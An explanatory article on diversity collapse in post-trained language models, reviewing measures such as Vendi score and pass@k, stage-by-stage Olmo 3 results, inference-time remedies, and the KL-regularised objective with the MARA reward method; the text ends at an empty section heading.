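# Should output diversity be trained into language models or recovered when they are used?

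## What output diversity is and where it can be supplied

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or viewpoint. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then give it further training, called post-training, to make it helpful, safe or good at particular tasks. Post-training makes individual answers much better, but it also tends to concentrate them on one or a few of the many acceptable ones, an effect researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse. Some researchers want to change the training so that it preserves diversity. Others would supply diversity at inference time, when people use the finished model and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed.

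Few prompts are as open as "Write a story". In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four current models this prompt and four close rewordings, running each prompt 1,000 times per model, and collected 20,000 stories. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and the names Mara and Elara, appears in 88.3% of the stories. The name Elias is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

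Any one of these stories might please the person who asked for it. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, the sameness persists partly because people can see it only when they compare many stories.

### One prompt, one distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the program draws a stop marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the stop marker. A fixed prompt therefore defines a single distribution over answers, and each time the prompt is run, the answer is a new draw from that distribution.

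Nobody can write out that distribution for stories, but it is easy to do for numbers, as Ansari (2026) did in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. Ansari asked models for a random integer between 1 and N and computed the probability of each integer without sampling. In all 15 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the tuned version was further from an even distribution. The most extreme case was Google's small model gemma-3-4b with N at 30. Making the base version's distribution even would require moving 13.5% of its probability between integers, compared with 96.6% for the tuned version, which is almost the maximum possible. When the reply had already been started with "Answer: ", the tuned version gave the number 17 a probability of 1.000.

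The narrowness comes mainly from the model rather than the sampler. A common sampler setting that discards the least likely tokens increased the distance from an even spread by a median of only 0.035, on a scale that runs almost to 1.

An even spread is the right target when a prompt asks for a random number, but most prompts have no such target. A question with one correct answer should get the same answer every time, and nobody knows how many good stories should contain a lighthouse. Some of a base model's variety also comes from bad answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, drew ten answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B and grouped those with equivalent meaning. The base version averaged 8.13 groups and the tuned version 2.58, but a separate scoring model rated the base answers 1.28 and the tuned ones 7.62. Whether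 post-training removes variety, whether anyone is worse off for it, and where to restore variety are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

### What each stage of post-training rewards

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. A model that closely fits a narrow set of examples therefore produces a narrow range of outputs.

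Preference tuning comes next and uses judgements of which of two answers is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that first uses these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

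Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the output. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The model receives a fixed reward if its mathematical answer matches the known one or its text meets a stated constraint, and no reward otherwise.

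In their ordinary forms, these methods score an answer alone or against one other answer, not as part of a set. A second correct solution that takes a different route gets the same reward as a repeat of the first, so the reward does not favor a model that produces both solutions over one that repeats the first.

Reinforcement learning can also move a model far from its starting point, and the model's performance outside the training tasks then drops. To limit this, developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it grows as the model drifts from a fixed earlier model, called the reference model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reference as the strong, general model from the previous stage. A larger penalty weight, β, keeps the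 new model closer to the reference. This doesn't necessarily preserve variety, because the reference in RLHF is typically the SFT model, which may already have narrowed. The exact form of the penalty also matters, and some RLVR recipes omit the penalty.

### Sixteen answers, two ideas

Suppose someone sends a post-trained model one of Wang and colleagues' example prompts, "suggest a summer trip destination in the US", sixteen times. Eight answers recommend Yellowstone and eight recommend the coast of Maine, each in fresh phrasing. How diverse is the set? That depends on the measure, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, set out the usual ones:

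- Distinct word sequences: the number of different short runs of tokens in the set, relative to the number one would expect for that much text. Sixteen fresh phrasings score well.
- Embedding distance: a separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is one minus the average similarity across all pairs. Zero means that the answers all coincide.
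- Vendi score: an estimate, from the same similarities, of how many distinct answers the set effectively contains. It runs from 1, when all sixteen are identical, to 16, when no two have anything in common.

To compute the Vendi score, one makes a table of the pairwise similarities between answers and divides it by the number of answers. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting table sum to 1 and behave like the shares of the set that belong to separate ideas. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). With an ideal embedding, which gives two answers a similarity of 1 if they name the same place and 0 otherwise, the trip example has two shares of one half and scores exactly 2. Fifteen answers naming Yellowstone and one naming Maine would score 1.26.

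*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that responded to the same prompt with genuinely different ideas. Their embeddings had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because such answers still share a topic, a length and a register. If the similarity in the trip example were 0.7 instead of 0, the Vendi score would drop from 2 to about 1.5, even though the answers would still contain two different ideas. The score is useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but it underestimates the number of ideas.

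Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can change in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base and reasoning versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, on story prompts. The reasoning version had a higher word-sequence score (0.80 versus 0.23) but a lower embedding distance (0.20 versus 0.54).

Viewpoint is harder to measure than either. Sixteen essays on rent control could differ in vocabulary, examples and argument and still all oppose it. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect when a distribution narrows but cannot show which perspectives have gone. Identifying those requires a person or program to label the stance of each answer.

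For mathematics and code, another measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. At sixteen attempts, the first model is still at 50%, while the second is above 99.99%.

All of this concerns repeated answers from a single model, but different models can also give similar answers. Someone who gets a lighthouse from one company's model may well get one from another company's. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended queries, 50 times each. Within a single model, the average similarity of the answers to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ran from 0.71 to 0.82, so pooling several models may add less variety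 than one would hope.

Schaeffer and colleagues think these figures overstate the problem, since 20% to 32% of their different-idea pairs also exceed 0.8. They still accept that model answers are concentrated. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and without a matched set of human answers we can't tell how much narrower the models' answers are than those of the people whose writing they were trained on.

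### Where the variety could come from

One argument for changing the training objective is that drawing more samples cannot practically recover an answer whose probability post-training has pushed close to zero. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse in diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their inference-time test was narrow, however. They stopped reasoning models from writing out their reasoning, and variety did not return. This result is good evidence that the collapse lies in the weights, but much weaker evidence that other inference-time remedies would fail.

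Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked tuned models for several different stories in one reply. This made the stories more varied, but still less varied than those from the base models. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that neither negative prompting nor changing the temperature made model-written stories much less alike. Jiang and colleagues point out that variety preserved in training reaches every user by default, including those who would never think to ask for it, though their revised text presents training as one part of a broader approach.

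*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that variety doesn't have to come from the model's distribution. A random number generator outside the model can make the choices, and the model need only list the options and carry out the one selected. On this view, a more reliable model is a better source of variety because it follows these instructions more faithfully.

Some of the best support comes from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it returned A every time. When asked in a single call to state the distribution, it gave 70 and 30, which ordinary software can then sample from. This test was easy because the prompt already contained the numbers.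 On real survey questions, describing the public's answers in one call still came closer to the human results than pooling the answers of simulated respondents, with a distance of 0.22 compared with 0.46 for pooling.

Rewording a question can be enough to stop a model from repeating a favourite answer. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that everyday rephrasings of a request for a random number cut the favourite answer of an SFT version of Olmo 3, 42, from 73% to 13%. But when asked for a random popular butterfly, the same model named the Monarch in 30 out of 30 answers, and it kept naming it in 93% of rephrasings. Across four models, only about a quarter of such fixed choices survived rephrasing. Those that did were also harder to remove by further fine-tuning, so they are a problem both for training diversity into models and for recovering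 it when they are used.

Recovering diversity at inference is cheaper and gives users more control. Schaeffer and colleagues note that anyone can apply an inference-time fix immediately and cheaply, while only developers can retrain a model. Wang and colleagues add that training for diversity changes the same distribution that a model's safety and helpfulness depend on, and could damage both. A novelist may want twenty openings, while an accountant wants the same answer every time, and both can get what they want if the model varies its output only on request. Someone has to make that request, but a company can build it into its product.

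Much of the dispute is about whether a model has lost the missing answers or just doesn't give them in response to a plain prompt. It hasn't lost them in the case of numbers, since a model that always picks 17 can write 18 when told to. The case of ideas is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt that asked for originality. Embedding-based diversity rose, but the effective number of distinct ideas increased from 3.34 to at most 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

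A third possibility is that the objective is fine and the training data should change. Springer and colleagues argue that SFT teaches a model the narrow range of meanings in its examples as well as their good behavior. They tagged pretraining documents with notes on topic and content, then fine-tuned the model to write from such tags without retraining how it chooses them. On stories, their 2.5-billion-parameter model closed roughly 85% of the gap to the base model. The method requires changes to pretraining, so it is a larger undertaking than replacing a fine-tuning set.

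The lighthouse stories are hard to explain by training data alone. Hamilton and Mimno searched the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data and found that only 3,053 contained any of their 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data, so a small number of examples in the later stages may have had an outsized effect. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the make-up of the data determined when and how sharply diversity fell, but two versions of Olmo 3 with different data ended up with similarly low diversity.

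## Olmo 3: which training stage loses diversity

Researchers first blamed diversity collapse on RLHF. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus (2022) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 odd questions such as "are bugs real?" and got almost the same reply each time, that there is no one answer to this question. The model often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci, an OpenAI model without instruction training, spread its probability fairly evenly. Janus also raised the temperature, a sampler setting, to make unlikely tokens more likely. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

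Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model and added a correction. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI used SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Some of those outputs may have come from RLHF models, so RLHF could still have had an indirect effect.

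Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the work, published a follow-up titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It repeated the number prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the spike at 97 did not appear. One commenter objected that token probabilities can miss mode collapse, because a model may have many possible words at every step and still end every story with a wedding.

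In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction between the diversity of next-token predictions and the diversity of whole outputs. They measured each in a controlled series of models and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF on two base models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. The RLHF models did better on inputs unlike their training data, but their summaries were significantly less diverse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following.

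### Three routes from one base model

According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier work had compared training methods without asking how much the training data mattered. Olmo 3 let them look at both, because its developers released the data and a copy of the model after each stage. They tested 13 of these copies, or checkpoints, all with about 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from three lines of training:

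- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million worked examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow.
- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT data are about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then goes through DPO and RLVR too.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model. There are six versions, with different rewards and lengths of training.

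Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. For Think, the researchers removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

The table shows how much the average embedding distance between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base diversity kept |
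|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's diversity loss happens at SFT, while Instruct also loses a lot at DPO. The same method can therefore have very different effects, depending on the state of the model beforehand. Karouzos and colleagues think that DPO reduces Think's diversity only a little because SFT has already narrowed its answers so much.

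The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the embedding distance fell from 0.353 in the base model to 0.119 after Think's SFT, rose to 0.327 after Instruct's SFT, and fell to 0.158 after DPO.

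This is some of the study's best evidence that SFT data matter and that further training can restore diversity after a collapse. But Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that part of the recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model on any data. Both lines also passed through the same collapsed checkpoint, so they are not independent routes to the same level of diversity. This weakens the paper's conclusion that data determine when diversity falls but not how low it ends up.

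The reinforcement-learning stage is also hard to interpret. It used no KL penalty in either line, yet diversity rose 4 points in Think and fell 5 points in Instruct. The paper suggests that dropping the penalty can partly reverse the loss of diversity from DPO, but these small, opposite changes are weak evidence for that.

### How much RL-Zero gives up

RL-Zero keeps diversity, but its quality is lower than that of Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its versions solved 50% to 61% on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, about 80% for Instruct and about 93% for Think. On IFEval, which tests whether a text obeys stated rules such as a word limit, RL-Zero averaged 49% and Think 79%. When another language model compared stories, it chose RL-Zero's over the base model's about half the time, and chose Think's and Instruct's over the base model's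 more than 97% of the time.

On most tasks, then, RL-Zero is close to the base model in both quality and diversity. Its 93% figure may be due more to how little the training changed the model than to a method that preserves diversity.

One exception is a version trained for longer on code, which solved 66.5% of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, on the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. The average distance between its working programs, measured with code-specific embeddings, was 0.124, almost the same as Think's 0.126 and below the base model's 0.168. On a measure of differences in program structure, it scored 0.576, closer to the base model's 0.590 than to Think's 0.531. The base model solves so few of these problems that its diversity figures are uncertain. Still, when reinforcement learning substantially improved performance, at least one measure showed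 the working programs becoming more alike.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Sixteen answers to a mathematics problem can differ because some are wrong, so training that removes the wrong ones reduces diversity harmlessly. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from narrowing among good answers, using six tasks where a program can check the result. They computed the embedding distance across all 16 answers and across the correct ones only. A fall in only the first measure comes from removing errors, while a fall in the second means that the correct answers have become more alike.

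In the paper, the share of the diversity loss that remained among correct answers was 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (a set of short Python exercises) and less than 10% for HumanEval.

The MBPP figure does not match the scores in the paper's appendix. Between the base model and the final Think model, the distance fell by 0.202 across all answers and by 0.132 across correct ones, which would make the share about 65%. The loss of good solutions in code may therefore be larger than the text suggests. The method also leaves out any problem that a model solved fewer than two times out of 16, so weak and strong models are compared on slightly different problems.

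The size of the loss matters as well as the share. On GSM8K, the Vendi score for correct answers fell from 1.7 in the base model to 1.3 in Think. The base model's correct solutions had little variety to lose, at least by this measure. On story prompts, the score for all answers fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

IFEval is perhaps the most worrying of the six. A text passes if it follows the stated rules, so many different texts could pass, and most of the lost diversity was among passing texts. IFEval is also the closest to open-ended writing of the tasks with an automatic check.

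For summaries, by contrast, much of the variety lost during DPO was probably bad writing. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, DPO reduced the distance between Instruct's summaries from 0.223 to 0.075, but the share of summaries that a language-model judge preferred to the reference summary rose from 20% to 95%. We can't say exactly how much of the lost variety was bad writing, because there is no correct-only figure for summaries.

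### What this does to majority voting

Majority voting samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer. It counts only final answers, so two correct solutions add to the same total even if their reasoning differs. Variety helps indirectly, because solutions that take different approaches are less likely to share a mistake.

Voting over 16 answers per problem raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had little room to improve, because it was already at 93% and no model in the study solved more than 97% of the problems even once in 16 attempts. Karouzos and colleagues instead attribute the small gain to Think's nearly identical answers.

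Comparing models at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero version and a version of Think that had to answer without written reasoning each scored about 49% with a single answer. The RL-Zero version's correct solutions were about twice as diverse, and voting added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for the Think version. The two models differ in other ways too, but one would expect this result if diversity makes voting more effective.

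The more varied model is not necessarily the better choice for someone who wants correct answers. On GSM8K, one answer from Think is right more often than a vote among 16 answers from the base model. Voting can also reduce accuracy. It did so for every model on TruthfulQA, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception that the question was designed to test for.

### The test behind "inference alone"

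The claim that inference alone cannot fix the collapse rests on one test. Karouzos and colleagues wanted to find out whether Think's answers were alike because it reasoned before answering, so they stopped it from writing out its reasoning by placing an empty reasoning section at the start of its reply.

Diversity hardly changed on most tasks. The paper's text says that it did not recover on any task, but the appendix shows that it clearly did for summaries. On Reddit posts, the distance between Think's summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose on both sets of news articles. But the share of Reddit summaries that the judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the recovered variety probably came from poor summaries.

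Turning off written reasoning is therefore a bad way to get useful variety, but the researchers tried little else. They kept the sampler settings fixed for all the tuned models and varied the temperature only for the base model. They did not ask the models for an unusual answer, or for several different answers in one reply. Even if the collapse is "in the weights", such prompts might still recover variety, because the weights also determine how a model responds to prompts that nobody tried.

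Janus had already found that when the prompt imitated a session in the programming language Python, text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers more evenly than davinci did. The same code worked much less well inside a chat. This is only one model and one easy task, but it shows that the same weights could produce a wider distribution than they did on the plain prompt.

### One answer that covers several

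A model that gives a narrower set of answers can still present more viewpoints in each one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, drawing five answers to each. GPT-4 labelled every answer as yes, no, both or other. Most of the chat model's answers presented both sides, while most of the base model's took only one.

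The chat model's five answers to a question shared more words than the base model's, with an average overlap of 0.36 compared with 0.17. But they were also far longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of views.

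They also checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer covered. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer were usually rated unhelpful.

For a person who asks a contested question once, an answer that gives both sides is probably better than a random draw from one-sided answers. But if a model always gave both sides, a measure that compares whole answers would show a collapse in diversity. This could explain some of the 78% loss that Karouzos and colleagues found on PRISM, a dataset of value-laden conversations.

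The argument doesn't apply to every task. One story can't include five alternative stories, and a simulated survey respondent who answers "both" isn't useful to a pollster. Even on contested questions, a one-sentence summary of a view is not the same as a good argument for it.

Lake and colleagues also tried to improve the base model's answers by putting three example questions with good answers before each controversial question. GPT-4's helpfulness rating for the base model rose from 2.21 to 4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. The average overlap between the base model's answers rose only from 0.17 to 0.23. Someone with access to a base model can therefore get much, but not all, of the chat model's improvement in helpfulness without most of the loss of diversity.

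### Counting only the good answers

Users who draw many samples usually throw the bad ones away. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only variety among good outputs, which it calls effective semantic diversity. Its 108 programming prompts each describe an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and let the model decide what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. Two programs count as the same if all their outputs match. The basic score is the number of different valid programs divided by the 32 drawn for each prompt.

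Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models scored higher after preference tuning than the base models or models with SFT alone. The gain over SFT was clear with reinforcement learning but not statistically significant with DPO. However, the valid programs from preference-tuned models were more repetitive.

These two results are compatible. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, and 9 of them are distinct, while a preference-tuned model writes 28 valid programs out of 32, and 16 are distinct. The preference-tuned model repeats itself much more, but it still gives its user more distinct valid programs.

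How far this holds depends on the number of samples. With only 32, each broken program wastes an attempt. Someone who can draw thousands and filter them automatically might do better with a model that fails more often but repeats itself less. The main comparisons also use a version of the score based on pairs of programs, in which the paper counts a valid program and a broken one as different, so the score partly measures how much a model mixes valid programs with broken ones.

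The evidence on stories is weaker. No test can establish whether a story works, so Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. They then multiplied the difference between two stories by the quality of both. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on this measure, although their stories were more alike before adjusting for quality. A large enough improvement in quality can raise the score even if the number of different plots falls, so a novelist looking for plots would want to see quality and diversity separately.

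### Using people as the standard

The base model is a convenient standard for diversity, but there's no particular reason to think it has the right amount. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people instead. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, two of them will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Two answers from a model that always says yes will agree every time, so the ratio of the model's collision probability to people's is 1.92. A ratio above 1 means the model has too little diversity, and a ratio below 1 means it has too much.

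They tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys, telling each model which demographic group to answer for. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on real people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model had a median ratio within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller amounts of data could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey before coming back down.

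Before fine-tuning, two Gemma models wrote solutions to programming problems that were more alike than people's accepted solutions, while two Qwen models wrote solutions that were less alike. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of diversity. Some of Qwen's extra variety may have been mistakes, because the human programs had passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

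Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's diversity can be from human diversity. The gap between the model's collision probability and the human one is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. SFT on human answers is designed to reduce this divergence, so a model that fits those answers closely enough must also match their diversity, whether it started out more or less diverse than they are.

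This agrees with the Olmo 3 results, where SFT on the outputs of two models left a narrow range of answers and SFT on broader data widened it again. The 13 checkpoints do not include Think's two teachers, so this study cannot establish whether Think reproduced their narrow range or narrowed it further. If it reproduced their range, more varied examples would be the obvious remedy at the SFT stage, but they might not be enough for the finished model, since DPO removed nearly all the diversity that Instruct had regained.

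## Why the standard reinforcement-learning objective can favour one answer

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual reinforcement-learning objective is partly responsible for the loss of diversity, because under common settings even a perfectly trained model would give almost all its probability to one answer.

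### The best model under the objective

For a fixed prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for the same answer, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E is an average over the model's own answers, and KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over those answers. Putting everything under one average gives

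J(π) = −β E[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The quantity π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a proper distribution, π*, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Training cannot change Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π* itself:

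π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

DPO has the same optimum. To compare two answers, one divides their probabilities, and Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two stories, and the reward model scores the first one 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is e (about 2.7) times as likely to write the first story as the second. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it is e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely, so in practice the second story would never appear.

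Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) apply this to human preferences in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, a well-fitted reward model scores the first one log 4 higher. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the first answer become 4^10, about a million to one. They put typical values of β in RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1. Even a 55–45 split, which might reflect only a slight preference for familiar phrasing, becomes about 7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 500 million to 1 at β = 0.01.

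Raising β reduces the influence of rewards, but it doesn't always increase diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues built a small example in which one good answer has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1 but is less probable under the reference model. At the optimum, the two are equally likely only when β is about 0.13. A lower β favours the answer with the higher reward, and a higher β favours the one that is more probable under the reference model.

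Correct answers usually earn equal rewards in RLVR. The exponential factor is then 1 for any pair of them, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever β is. If the reference model uses one correct method fifteen times as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

### Turning the KL divergence round

The penalty in the standard objective is a reverse KL divergence. It averages over the new model's answers, so the new model can drop an answer that the reference model gives and incur little penalty. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's answers and grows very large if the new model almost never gives one of them. Researchers often call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", so replacing reverse KL with forward KL looks like an easy fix.

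GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two humps. Reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, while forward KL stretches it across both. A more flexible model can match both humps under either divergence, so what matters is the shape of the target. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

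where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. (This assumes that the reference model can produce an answer with the highest reward.) Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their reference ratio here too.

When rewards differ, forward KL suppresses the weaker answers less than reverse KL does. If two answers each have a reference probability of 0.5 and their rewards are 1 and 0.9, then at β = 0.001 the weaker answer gets about 0.5% of the probability under forward KL and almost none under reverse KL. Someone who drew sixteen answers under forward KL would still usually see only the stronger one. Forward KL may nevertheless help in practice, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues for trying alternatives to reverse KL in RLVR.

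### A bonus for the rarer answer

The ratio formula also suggests a remedy, which is to give the rarer of two good answers a bonus that cancels its lower reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, and the reward function scores them.
2. Answers that reach a chosen threshold count as good. In mathematics the threshold can be the reward for a correct answer, and with a reward model it can be a high percentile of the batch's scores.
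3. The good answer with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z.
4. Every good answer y receives the reward R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)). The other answers keep their original rewards.
5. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the model using these rewards.

Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and wrong answers a total of 0.1. Correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy under the standard objective gives the correct answers probabilities of 67% and 33%. Under MARA, the first answer is the anchor, and the second gets a bonus of 0.1 × log(0.6/0.3) = 0.069. This bonus doubles the second answer's weight, since exp(0.069/0.1) is 2, so both correct answers end up at 50%.

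MARA needs no outside measure of diversity, but this is also a weakness because its formulas count each exact string of tokens as a separate answer. If one good plot has a thousand acceptable phrasings and another has ten, treating all good strings equally gives the first plot a hundred times as much probability. MARA also gives the largest bonuses to the least probable strings that pass the threshold, so if the reward model sometimes overrates strange text, training could strongly favour that text.

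### What MARA changed

GX-Chen and colleagues first asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They ran standard training with several β values and random seeds. All but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split, and they learned the format just as well.

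For the chat experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on real users' prompts with a reward model, then generated ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Model | Test reward | Distinct word sequences | Embedding distance | Distinct ideas in 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 0.413 ± 0.015 | 0.220 ± 0.009 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
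| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 0.497 ± 0.014 | 0.193 ± 0.009 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 0.514 ± 0.014 | 0.192 ± 0.008 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 0.186 ± 0.008 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 0.568 ± 0.012 | 0.193 ± 0.009 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

MARA did not improve embedding distance, which stayed below the starting model's level in every trained model. The reverse-KL version's small lead in distinct ideas is well within the error. The forward-KL version produced 4.62 distinct ideas, compared with 3.88 for RLOO, a gap of about two standard errors. MARA increased variety in wording more consistently, as one might expect from a method that evens out the probabilities of strings.

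The third test was drug design, where a chemist wants many different promising molecules. Adding MARA to REINVENT, an established method, raised the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. The number scoring above 0.85 rose by 11% and 12%, but results varied a lot between runs. These figures are for one of the three values that GX-Chen and colleagues tried for a setting called sigma. Across all three, MARA found more molecules in 9 of 12 comparisons. It didn't clearly widen the range of chemical structures. On the first task, the number of structurally separate groups above 0.80 was 59 ± 8 with MARA and 67 ± 3 without it.

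### How much collapse is built in

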